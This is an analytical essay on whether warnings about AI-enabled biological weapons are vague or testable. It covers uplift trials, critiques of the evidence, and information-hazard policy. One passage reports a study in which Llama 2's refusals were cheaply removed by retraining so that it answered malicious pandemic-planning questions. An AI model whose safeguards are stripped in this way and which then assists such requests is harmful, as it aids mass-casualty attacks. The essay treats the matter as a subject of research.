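# Vagueness and testability in claims about AI-enabled biological weapons

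## What warnings about AI and biological weapons claim

A biological weapon is a germ or toxin that someone prepares and releases to cause harm. Since 2023, AI companies, academics and government bodies have warned that artificial intelligence may make such weapons easier to build. Critics answer that these warnings rarely specify the attacker, the kind of agent, the number of deaths or the date, so no event could show them wrong. Concern about this risk has already led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to run filters that block answers related to biological weapons. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the cost of these filters at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models.

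### The terms of the debate

"AI" here covers two kinds of tool. A large language model (LLM) is a general model that reads and writes text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A biological design tool is a specialised model, trained on biological data, that predicts or designs proteins or genomes. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Anyone can question an LLM in plain words, but using design tools still requires expertise. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its writer, who holds a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results.

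The two tools prompt different worries. At a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises, several participants thought that LLMs lower the barriers for a wider range of users, while others feared that design tools raise the ceiling on what skilled actors can do. The line between them is blurring, since an LLM can increasingly operate specialised tools on a user's behalf. It still matters which one a speaker means. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, asks for this to be settled first, partly to stop people crediting AI with "near-magical qualities". She reports that the US National Academies judged in March 2025 that current or near-term tools could help to design toxins, but that modifying or creating pathogens lay beyond the tools of the day. On that assessment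 "AI can help design a biological weapon" was roughly true of one agent class and false of another. (An agent class is a broad category: toxin, non-contagious pathogen or contagious pathogen.)

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. It cannot be measured until someone specifies the "without" case, which researchers call the baseline. A person who otherwise has only a textbook gains more from a chatbot than a person who already has internet search and a helpful colleague. Uplift also depends on the threat actor, meaning whoever would carry out the attack, from a lone individual with no training to a state laboratory. Sundaram notes that the usefulness of AI depends on the stage of the work and on what the people involved can already do. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

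### One warning, marked up

Amodei, by contrast, starts with people who have the malice but lack the skill. He published his essay on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In its best-known sentence on biology, he worries that there may be many such people, and that "if they have access to an easy way to kill millions of people", then "sooner or later one of them will do it". The table compares what he specifies in that sentence with what he adds elsewhere in the essay.

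| Element | In the sentence | Elsewhere in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Malicious people of otherwise average ability, possibly many | A "disturbed loner"; someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology; ideological terrorists; experts who could do more harm than before |
| Agent class | None | Biology is his greatest worry, with the stress on agents that spread by themselves |
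| Scale | A method able to kill millions; no figure for the attack itself | Casualties "potentially in the millions or more" |
| Date | "Sooner or later" | "A few years", with a bet against an attack the instant it becomes possible |
| Probability | Certainty, once the condition holds | "A serious risk of a major attack" |
| Comparison case | None | Google search, for the models of 2023; by mid-2025, a likelihood of success that LLMs "perhaps" double or triple |

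A critic who quotes the sentence alone therefore makes it look less informative than it is in context, but some gaps remain. Amodei gives the multiplier without the starting rate. Doubling a one-in-a-thousand chance of success gives two in a thousand, while doubling 30% gives 60%. His claim is also conditional on someone having an easy way to kill millions. While nobody has one, perhaps because the filters work, he would expect no attacks.

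The timing is the largest gap, and a little arithmetic shows its size. Suppose that *N* people have both the wish and the means to attack, and that each has the same independent chance *q* of doing so in a given year. The probability of at least one attack within *t* years is then

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*Nt*), or approximately 1 − e^(−*Nqt*).

For any *q* above zero, this probability climbs towards 1 as the years pass, so "sooner or later" holds for almost any standing risk, however small. Suppose there are a million such people, a number chosen only for illustration. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year, the probability of an attack in the first year is about 63%. If each has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance, it is about 1% a year, and an attack becomes more likely than not only after about 69 years. The sentence is consistent with both cases, though a government would presumably act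 differently in each.

Amodei reasons this way when he adds up the risk "across millions of people and a few years of time", and he recognizes that *q* is uncertain. The objection he rates highest is that *q* is tiny because bad actors may not want to use the capability: the work takes months of patience, the attacker may catch the disease, and victims are hard to select. He calls this flimsy protection but gives no number. In testimony to the US Senate in 2023, he gave a similar warning with a time frame in years. He declines to describe methods, which is a common precaution against information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm.

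### Four different faults

"Vague" does duty for at least four complaints about a sentence like this one, and they call for different repairs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a widely shared account on which a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Easy" is vague because Amodei expects an LLM to guide its user over weeks or months, and it is unclear whether a process that long counts as easy. Drawing a line, even a somewhat arbitrary one, would fix this. Philosophers distinguish vagueness from generality, and much of what critics dislike is generality. The phrase "a biological agent", for example, has fairly clear limits but covers a great deal. A general claim is harder to refute than a specific one because more outcomes would make it true.

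An ambiguous term has several meanings, each of which may be precise. "AI" can mean an LLM or a design tool. "Uplift" can mean a higher score on a written test, a better chance of finishing laboratory work or a larger expected death toll, so two people can agree that a model "gives uplift" while believing different things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, so the boundary between the two is in dispute. They still differ in practice, because a speaker can resolve ambiguity by choosing one of the meanings, whereas resolving vagueness requires setting a limit on what the term covers.

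A claim is unsupported when no public evidence backs it, however precisely it is worded. "An attack with a contagious pathogen will kill at least 10,000 people in 2031" is precise, but it was invented for this example. The "doubling or tripling" figure is a milder case. Amodei attributes it to Anthropic's own measurements, but in the passage where he gives it he names neither the test nor the people who took it. A reader who doubts the figure needs the data rather than a tighter definition.

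A claim is unfalsifiable when no observation could count against it. Even a precisely worded claim can have this fault. "Some lone attacker will one day kill at least 10,000 people with a contagious pathogen" specifies an actor, a type of agent and a minimum death toll, but it sets no deadline, so no number of years without such an attack can refute it.

### What a claim forbids

The idea that a serious claim must risk being wrong comes mainly from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalls reaching it by comparing Einstein's theory of gravitation with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a calculable amount, making the star appear slightly out of place. If astronomers had found no shift during the eclipse of 1919, the theory would have failed. Adler's theory ran no such risk, because it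 could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. Popper concluded that a good scientific theory is a prohibition: "it forbids certain things to happen", and the more it forbids the better. He accepted that some theories are more testable than others, and he called predicting things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail a "soothsayer's trick".

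The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his requirement that investigators lay down the criteria of refutation beforehand, because almost any result can look like support to someone who interprets it afterwards. A claim is therefore testable if its author says in advance which observations would count against it, and how strongly. Amodei's sentence rules out only a world in which many malicious people have an easy means of mass killing and none of them ever uses it. Nobody could observe that, because "ever" has no end date. With a deadline and a way to tell when many malicious people have such a means, the sentence would rule out something definite.

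An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought such claims could be useful and could become testable later, as Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy did. He also accepted some ways of rescuing a theory after a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune. Their rescue was legitimate because it produced a new prediction that could have failed.

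One kind of statement common in this debate, the "could" claim, fits the scheme badly. "A novice could build a biological weapon with an LLM" says that something is possible. It is hard to refute for the same reason as "unicorns exist", an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: failing to find one here does not show that there is none elsewhere. If a hundred novices fail, the next might still succeed, or might have a better model. The failures do make the claim less likely, and more so the harder people have searched in the places where a success should turn up.

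The other is the statement of probability. A hundred heads in a row do not strictly contradict the claim that a coin is fair, since a fair coin can land that way. But observers can compare how probable the result would be under each rival claim. Suppose that 5% of novices finish some laboratory task with internet search alone, and someone claims that an LLM triples the rate to 15%. In a trial, 100 novices use the model and five succeed. This result does not strictly contradict the claim, but it is about 160 times more probable if the true rate is 5% than if it is 15%. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the trial should now give the tripling claim a chance of less than 1%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers of science prefer this approach, called Bayesian after Thomas Bayes, to outright falsification, partly because conclusive refutation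 is as hard to achieve as conclusive proof.

Rare events give much weaker evidence. A year without an attack has a probability of 99% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99.9% if it is 0.1%, so one such year barely helps to tell the two risks apart. Forecasters partly get around this by scoring many predictions together. The Brier score, a standard measure, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01. A lower average over many questions indicates a better forecaster. This method can't be applied to a warning that an attack "could" happen, because scoring requires a stated probability and a deadline.

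### Models, people and events

The kind of test a claim needs also depends on what the claim is about, and Amodei's essay makes claims of three kinds. His claim that LLMs are approaching the knowledge needed to create and release biological weapons is about models. He also writes that they may soon be useful enough to take someone with a technical degree through the whole process, which is a claim about what a person can do with a model. The "sooner or later" sentence is about events in the world.

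Researchers can test a claim about a model without laboratory work. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, built the Virology Capabilities Test from troubleshooting problems that stump specialists even with internet access. According to Transformer, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists on the test in 2025. This is good evidence about the model, but it leaves open whether a beginner could use the answers, because laboratory work also draws on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down.

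To test a claim about what people can do with AI, researchers need human participants, and preferably a comparison group and a wet lab, where participants handle real biological material. The non-profit Active Site ran such a trial with 153 novices, some using an LLM from mid-2025 and the rest only the internet. Transformer reports that 5–7% of participants in each group completed the three core tasks, and that the model gave no significant help. A model can score high on a written test and still give novices no significant help in the lab, because the two tests measure different things. The trial provides only indirect evidence about newer models and none about trained biologists.

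Claims about actual attacks have the least evidence to draw on. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers. Even a capable person may be stopped by a lack of motive, money or materials, by the risk of arrest, or by the difficulty of delivering the weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent, a chemical weapon, but released it so ineptly in the Tokyo subway in 1995 that it killed 14 people, when the cult's original plan might have killed hundreds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

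## The case that the warnings cannot be tested

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a well-regarded policy paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, partly because of the risk of biological weapons. (Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or alter the model.) In 2023 a pseudonymous author, 1a3orn, followed every citation in the paper that bore on biological risk for the review *Propaganda or Science*, and concluded that none gave good evidence for restricting open models.

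### Where the citations led

Some of the citations were only background. Two described chemistry systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4, one of which relied on 17 tools that human experts had designed, so they revealed little about what the language model itself added. Others led to company documents. The policy paper cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds, but OpenAI had described these compounds as "publicly available online". 1a3orn took this as a sign that GPT-4 added little to a web search.

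Anthropic's evidence was the best of the set. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning its models, and the company judged that an LLM without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. It said the effect was probably small at the time, but growing. Anthropic did not publish the data behind this judgement, so readers could not tell how small the effect was or whether the experts had spent a comparable time searching the web. 1a3orn counted it as "more than zero evidence", but not enough to base a law on.

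The remaining sources were scientific papers. The policy paper cited an overview of LLMs and biological design tools to show that models could help non-experts obtain weapons, but the overview left open how much better LLMs were than search engines. The overview drew partly on a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which the policy paper also cited twice directly. The exercise lasted one hour and had no comparison group. Apart from Anthropic's private data, it was the only experimental support, although the number of footnotes made the support look broader.

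1a3orn also pointed out that one charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, had backed most of the organisations involved, and suspected it of paying for a conclusion already reached. Even if this charge about motive were true, the organisations' claims could still be right, and they would be no harder to test.

### Substitutes and blockers

1a3orn judged the sources by two principles. The substitution principle requires evidence that an LLM provides information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. Encyclopedias already explain gunpowder, so a chatbot that explains it adds nothing to the danger. The blocker principle requires evidence that a lack of information is what stops attackers. Atomic bombs are hard to build mostly because refined uranium is hard to get, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. 1a3orn argued that if information makes up only 0.1% of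 the difficulty of building a biological weapon, an LLM can remove only that 0.1%.

AI companies use the substitution principle in their own defence. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report in which biosecurity experts described alarming answers from several chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. One of the experts, David Relman of Stanford University, said that a chatbot had answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A published fact is not "easily" available to someone who would never think to look for it. Speaking to Transformer, Jasper Götting of SecureBio similarly contrasted typing a single question with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Whether the internet is a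 substitute therefore depends on who is searching, and an expert's anecdote does not show whether it is one for a novice.

The blocker principle also needs a correction. The 0.1% figure comes from treating difficulty as a sum, but an attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances multiply. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the necessary knowledge and, independently, a 0.1% chance of managing everything else, the overall chance of success is one in 10,000. An LLM that raises the first figure to 20% doubles the overall chance to two in 10,000, however hard the other stages are. The blocker limits the overall chance to 0.1%, or one in 1,000, even for an attacker with perfect knowledge. A warning that AI "doubles the risk" and a reply that "information isn't the bottleneck" can therefore both be correct.

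### Two exercises without a control group

The classroom exercise comes from *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* by Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. The chatbots suggested candidate pathogens and gave advice on acquiring them. The researchers concluded from the groups' reports that LLMs would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible" once scientists had credibly identified such agents. They called their method "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". No group worked without a chatbot, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to isolate what the chatbots added.

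Later that year, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported a larger exercise in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*. They gave 17 people, from complete non-experts to biology graduate students, between one and three hours to plan how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. The standard version usually refused. The other version, which outside developers had retrained for about $200 to remove its safeguards, nearly always complied. Nobody obtained all the information needed, although one participant came close.

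This design did test one claim, that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open model. The retrained version stopped refusing, and if it had kept refusing, that would have counted against the claim. But the researchers had no comparison group working without a model, so they could not measure uplift.

Suppose that 12 of the 17 participants had found everything. If 12 of 17 people with only a search engine would have done the same, the uplift is zero. If only two would have, it is 59 percentage points. Success with the model would not show which was the case. Failure is more informative, because a model with which nobody succeeds cannot have raised the success rate. The result therefore counted modestly against the claim that Llama 2 gave people enough help to make a complete plan. But Gopal and colleagues were chiefly making a claim about later systems. They wrote that current models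 had arguably not crossed the dangerous threshold, and added, "Future models will." The participants' failure did not count against that prediction, although their success would have looked like evidence of present danger.

That is the basis of 1a3orn's most serious objection: nothing in the chain of sources, Anthropic's data aside, could have produced the answer that open models were fine. The rules of probability support the principle behind it. Before a test, the probability that a person gives a claim must equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after each result, weighted by how likely each result is:

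P(claim) = P(claim | success) × P(success) + P(claim | failure) × P(failure).

Suppose someone is 50% confident in a warning, thinks an exercise is 60% likely to succeed, and would become 70% confident if it did. A failure would then have to lower their confidence to 20%, because 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. Anyone who would become more worried after either result is not using the exercise as a test.

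Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They claimed only that LLMs help people judge quickly what is feasible and that ease affects behaviour, not that the information was "otherwise unattainable". 1a3orn replied by rewriting their passage with "Google search" in place of "LLMs". The new version reads just as well, but few people would ban search engines because of it. The parody shows that the argument is too weak to justify a ban by itself. The claim about ease is still testable, since researchers could time people working with and without a model.

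The MIT exercise drew wide attention despite its thin evidence. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) describe how the journal *Science* ran a news story on it and a "slew of reports" followed. These reports helped bring the subject to senior policymakers in the year of Britain's AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. Lentzos and colleagues call the anticipated risk "hypothetical" and ask for a more structured assessment, perhaps by an advisory body under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

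### A review of the public evidence

1a3orn had examined the sources of a single paper, whereas Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public literature more widely in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. The 13 researchers came from universities, research institutes and two AI developers, Cohere and Mistral. For each of two threat models, or accounts of how AI would lead to harm, they described the supposed mechanism, summarised the studies and judged what conclusions the evidence could support.

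In one threat model, LLMs help people gather information and plan an attack. The review tabulated four studies with human participants. Soice and colleagues did not compare LLM users with people who had only the internet. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI did, and neither found a statistically significant gain from using LLMs. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give the number of participants. In the other threat model, malicious actors use biological design tools to find toxins or make pathogens more dangerous. The review found no known case of real-world harm from this use. It concluded that the tools still failed in unexpected ways and required expertise and resources that would mostly limit the risk to states and other sophisticated users.

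Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns, and that biological harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate one. They added that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible". They were right to call the concerns unsupported rather than disproved, because the RAND study had 45 participants and OpenAI's had 100, and trials of that size can miss a real effect. Their finding is also dated, since it covers the models of 2024. In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. That was a developer's judgement about its own product, not a trial result, but it means that the earlier finding cannot be applied to current models without new evidence.

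### The missing mechanism and the missing attacker

Dean Ball raised a different objection in *AI Biorisk*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2024. He wrote that advocates of regulating AI models often fail to explain how AI would simplify the work enough for untrained people to make a novel weapon. He argued that such people also lack equipment and the ability to run experiments, and that anyone who has the training, the equipment and that ability probably does not need AI. He preferred controls on physical bottlenecks, such as the equipment that makes synthetic DNA.

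Ball was right that "AI lowers the barrier" is incomplete until someone says which barrier and for whom. But his dilemma leaves out the people in between. A trained biologist with a grudge might not need an LLM but could still gain from one. According to Transformer, such a person is more likely to succeed with AI's help than a random novice.

Al Mauroni, who writes on biodefence policy, makes the charge of vagueness most directly. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he asks, "Exactly what existing terrorist groups have these lofty goals? Name one." He also asks which states would use AI to develop a novel weapon, and what the probabilities are. Drawing on a 2005 study by the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg, he divides making and using a biological weapon into five steps. He grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with the middle three, but argues that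 warnings tend to leave out the first and last, which are obtaining the right agent and dispersing it.

His complaint partly fits one of the articles that provoked him. Nabi warns in *Biodefense blind spot* that the next great biological threat may begin "on a laptop with a commercially available AI model". The sentence gives no attacker, agent class or date, and because it says only "may", no outcome could prove it wrong. But Nabi then cites concrete findings, including an October 2025 report by Microsoft researchers that AI-designed proteins could get past DNA manufacturers' screening systems. Other researchers can check that finding, though it doesn't establish who would exploit the weakness or how likely they would be to succeed.

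The other article, by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, asks those who are worried to be more specific. In a passage Mauroni quotes, they object that AI companies fixate on a lone attacker with a virus and neglect states, organised groups and other weapons. They want separate safety tests because the technical steps differ. Anthropic has conceded part of the point in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which Transformer quotes, admitting to "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because it lacks access to restricted information.

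Claims about specific cases can also be hard to test. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of suspected biological misuse of its models. Wain-Hobson collects the reactions in *Anthropic Park 2*. The virologist Marc Eloit had seen no example that people could not have achieved without AI, although he thought AI put the protocols within reach of more people. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was "not possible to determine" how, if at all, the research related to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the researcher's publications, institution and funding. Wain-Hobson counters that all five users tried to hide who they were. Hiding their identities is some evidence about their intentions, but it does not show whether AI gave them any uplift.

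### Which complaints concern vagueness

The first three complaints below are about missing evidence, so better wording would not answer them. The others are about how people state their claims.

| Complaint | Pressed by | Fault | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with internet search | 1a3orn | Unsupported | Overtaken by controlled trials since January 2024 |
| Company data are private | 1a3orn, Ball | Unsupported | Still applies to Amodei's "doubling or tripling" figure |
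| No proof that information is the blocker | 1a3orn | Unsupported | Partly overtaken: a trial has covered laboratory tasks, but not a whole attack |
| No mechanism for untrained people | Ball | Too general | Partly met: Amodei describes an LLM guiding its user for weeks or months |
| No named attacker and no probability | Mauroni | Too general | Still applies to many warnings |
| Present and future models run together | Commenters on 1a3orn's review | Ambiguous | Disappears when the speaker names a model |
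| "Future models will", with no date | Follows from 1a3orn's objection | Unfalsifiable | Still applies wherever a claim has no deadline |

The most damaging complaint in 2023 was the lack of a control group, but that no longer describes the field. The RAND and OpenAI comparisons and Active Site's wet-lab trial found no significant overall benefit from the models, which favours the critics on the substance. But the trials also undercut the critics' broadest charge, that the warnings cannot be tested. 1a3orn had already assumed that a trial could test the claim when asking for a control group. The warnings about what novices could do with the models of 2023 were untested, which is a less serious fault than being untestable.

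A trial has to narrow the claim to test it. OpenAI used a single attack scenario, which made grading 100 responses manageable, but Walsh (2024) sees little reason to think that one scenario represents all the others. A null result in that scenario does little to refute a warning about "biological weapons" in general.

Better trials would not end the confusion between present and future models, because each side can pick the version of the claim that suits it. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one reader complained that critics attack claims about current chatbots which "nobody serious" makes. Another replied that an author of the Llama 2 exercise had just asserted that the model's release had already harmed everyone on Earth. A third quoted a footnote in which the policy paper took no position on whether existing models were too risky and made no prediction about the next generation.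 The footnote means that the paper did not exaggerate the danger of the models of 2023, but also that no trial of those models or their immediate successors could have shown it to be wrong.

A biologist who replied to 1a3orn's review wrote that there were "very good reasons" for keeping the detailed cases out of public view.

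## The case for withholding detail

The usual reason for keeping such cases private is fear of information hazards. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person could develop without further help. Sometimes just learning that something can be done is enough to create this hazard. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that is already public.

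Attention matters because an attacker has to find an approach that works among many possible ones. Suppose an attacker is considering 20 approaches, only one of which would work. A warning that highlights five of them, including the one that would work, cuts the search by three-quarters without adding any new facts. The substitution principle doesn't account for this kind of harm, because the information was already easy to find.

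### The hardest piece of the puzzle

How dangerous a fact is also depends on who learns it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a large state, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. Defenders can share easily discovered facts if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know them already. But if the attackers are many and unskilled, most of them might never find even an easy fact on their own. Warnings about novices with chatbots assume unskilled attackers, so they call for more caution about detail than warnings about states do.

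Lewis and colleagues compare a weapon to a puzzle in which the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to publish. That piece may be a practical knack rather than an experimental result. An attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage, so perfect help with a stage that the attacker already has a 50% chance of passing only doubles the overall chance. Help that raises the chance of passing another stage from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the overall chance by 100. Information about how to pass the limiting step, where an attacker is most likely to fail, therefore deserves the most protection.

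Secrecy can be worthwhile even if the secret will eventually come out. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) imagine a weapon design that represents 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If it isn't published now, others will make it widely known in ten years, leaving the world exposed for 20. Publishing it today lengthens the exposure by half, which they calculate adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That figure is right only if the design has a 5% probability of causing a catastrophe. If 5% is its share of the total risk, as their wording suggests, and the total is 4%, early publication adds only 0.1 points, so delay still helps, but 25 times less.

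Those who favor withholding detail also answer the objection that defenders need it. Engineers can usually patch a software flaw once they know about it, but weaknesses in human biology are often much harder to fix. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and adaptable vaccine technology would work against many threats, and defenders can pursue them without knowing exactly which threat will come.

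### The memo from Kabul

The standard example of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, the seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. They contained files about a chemical and biological weapons programme. In a message to Atif dated 15 April 1999, which the Combating Terrorism Center (2010) reproduces, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when the enemy drew attention to them by "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply with easily ...". The two men started the programme the following month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

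The message is striking evidence, but it does not prove that Western warnings created the programme. When al-Qaeda formalised its structure in the early 1990s, it already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2026) describes a longstanding ambition to acquire such weapons, which Osama bin Laden called a religious duty. The warnings probably steered an existing ambition towards biology.

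Zawahiri's interest came from a general claim that the weapons were easy to make, not from a technical detail. The memo is therefore an argument against loose alarm, and it doesn't justify publishing the alarm without a date and a probability. One biosecurity expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* goes further and argues that realistic accounts deter attackers. According to this expert, a story about one person building a weapon in a garage in two months will attract dangerous people, while the reality is two years of expensive work with many obstacles and a good chance of getting caught. But a determined attacker can also use a full list of obstacles to decide where to concentrate, so a realistic account has to convey how hard the work is without explaining which problem to solve first.

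### One publisher is enough

Secrecy fails if a single person breaks it, because published information can't be taken back. Suppose 25 people independently discover a dangerous idea, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The probability that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. In this situation, known as the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious member of the group in effect decides for everyone.

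Bakerlee and Alexanian, who also use the example of a twenty-fifth discoverer, advise people to consult others before they publish. If the 25 voted and published only when a majority agreed, the chance of a wrong publication would fall below one in a billion, provided that their errors were independent. People with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so consultation reduces the risk less in practice.

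By the same arithmetic, openness suffers when anyone can stop a discussion. If each of 25 colleagues has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a harmless topic, and one objection is enough, the group will drop about 72% of its harmless topics. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish make a similar complaint in their post *Bioinfohazards*, where they say that conversations end when someone cries "Info hazard!" and that nobody can give the reasons because these might be hazardous too.

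### Caution in practice

Written guidance is one way to reduce both errors. Bakerlee and Alexanian list topics that seem safe for people new to biosecurity to discuss. Newcomers may talk about an imaginary virus that kills 99% of those it infects and spreads as easily as measles, as long as nobody speculates about the biology behind it. They may mention that some suppliers of synthetic DNA fail to screen their orders, but a list of those suppliers would be hazardous. They may also discuss current LLMs' ability to explain well-known agents and the published methods of measuring it, but not the models' ideas for new weapons.

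Research organisations need a procedure for cases that no list anticipates. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra et al., 2025) proposes one for the Meselson Center, the part of RAND that works on biological threats. While drafting a proposal, the project's leaders spend up to half an hour on a form covering what hazardous information the work might produce, who could misuse it, how severe the harm might be and what benefits would be lost without it. If the project goes ahead, they complete a longer form within eight weeks and repeat both forms at the end, before publication.

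The researchers score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and look up the combination on a five-by-five grid. Each combination corresponds to one of four recommendations: full release, publication without hazardous parts such as the methods, sharing with selected people only, or not doing the research. A likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, for example, leads to publication without the methods. Managers make the final decision and can call in a review board that includes outside experts.

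Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid is least reliable for unlikely disasters, because a single likelihood score can cover probabilities of both 0.01% and 1%. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher. They recommend direct calculation for such cases. Warnings about engineered pandemics are mostly about disasters of this kind, so a developer who adopted the framework would still need to estimate a probability.

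Experts disagree about how cautious to be. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, interviewed more than a dozen and published eleven anonymous answers. One respondent would inform the public only when there is no other way to reach the right people, and recalls that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Another favours publicity when a weakness needs political action, arguing that capable adversaries can read the scientific literature themselves and that unskilled people could not use it. The argument about unskilled people is weaker if LLMs do what the warnings claim, because a model could help them act on a published idea.

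Secrecy can also weaken a defence directly. The expert who thinks that realism deters notes that the US government does not share every sequence it considers dangerous with the companies that screen DNA orders. Those companies may therefore fail to recognise and stop a suspicious order.

### What secrecy costs in credibility

When someone says "I have evidence, but I can't show you", outsiders cannot tell whether the speaker has good evidence. How much the statement should raise their confidence depends on how much more often people with good evidence make it than people without it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a speaker has good evidence. If 90% of speakers with good evidence would say this, and 30% of other speakers would too, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate to about 43%. If both groups would say it equally often, the estimate should stay at 20%.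 Sincere people who have misread their evidence will say it just as often as people who have read it correctly.

In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, a SecureBio employee defended the field's discretion but conceded that someone who misinterprets an example that is too dangerous to share "is still wrong". Outsiders can't identify such an error because they can't see the example.

Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which withholding detail prolonged a false alarm. In 2013, researchers identified what seemed to be a new variety of a known toxin, one that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They published the finding but withheld the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, which also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained the organism, they found that the toxin was less distinctive than the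 first team had thought and that an existing antitoxin worked. By contrast, any reader can catch the slip in Bakerlee and Alexanian's 2.5-point figure, because they published the example.

One of 80,000 Hours' experts suspects that colleagues' accounts of the threat contain severe mistakes, but cannot identify the mistakes without seeing the accounts. This expert is usually unimpressed by the secrets colleagues do share, and says a few people have used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of influence. Bostrom himself cautions that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

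Withholding detail is a bigger problem for newcomers, who can copy their senior colleagues' priorities but can't check them. If ten people then repeat the conclusion of one private briefing, they may look like ten independent sources, as happened with citations of the MIT classroom exercise.

1a3orn argued in the comments that an organisation seeking new laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning it does show. In 1a3orn's view, the organisation should set out its whole model of biological risk, including the role of LLMs, say what would count as evidence that LLMs do not add to the risk, and pay trusted opponents to examine the case with it.

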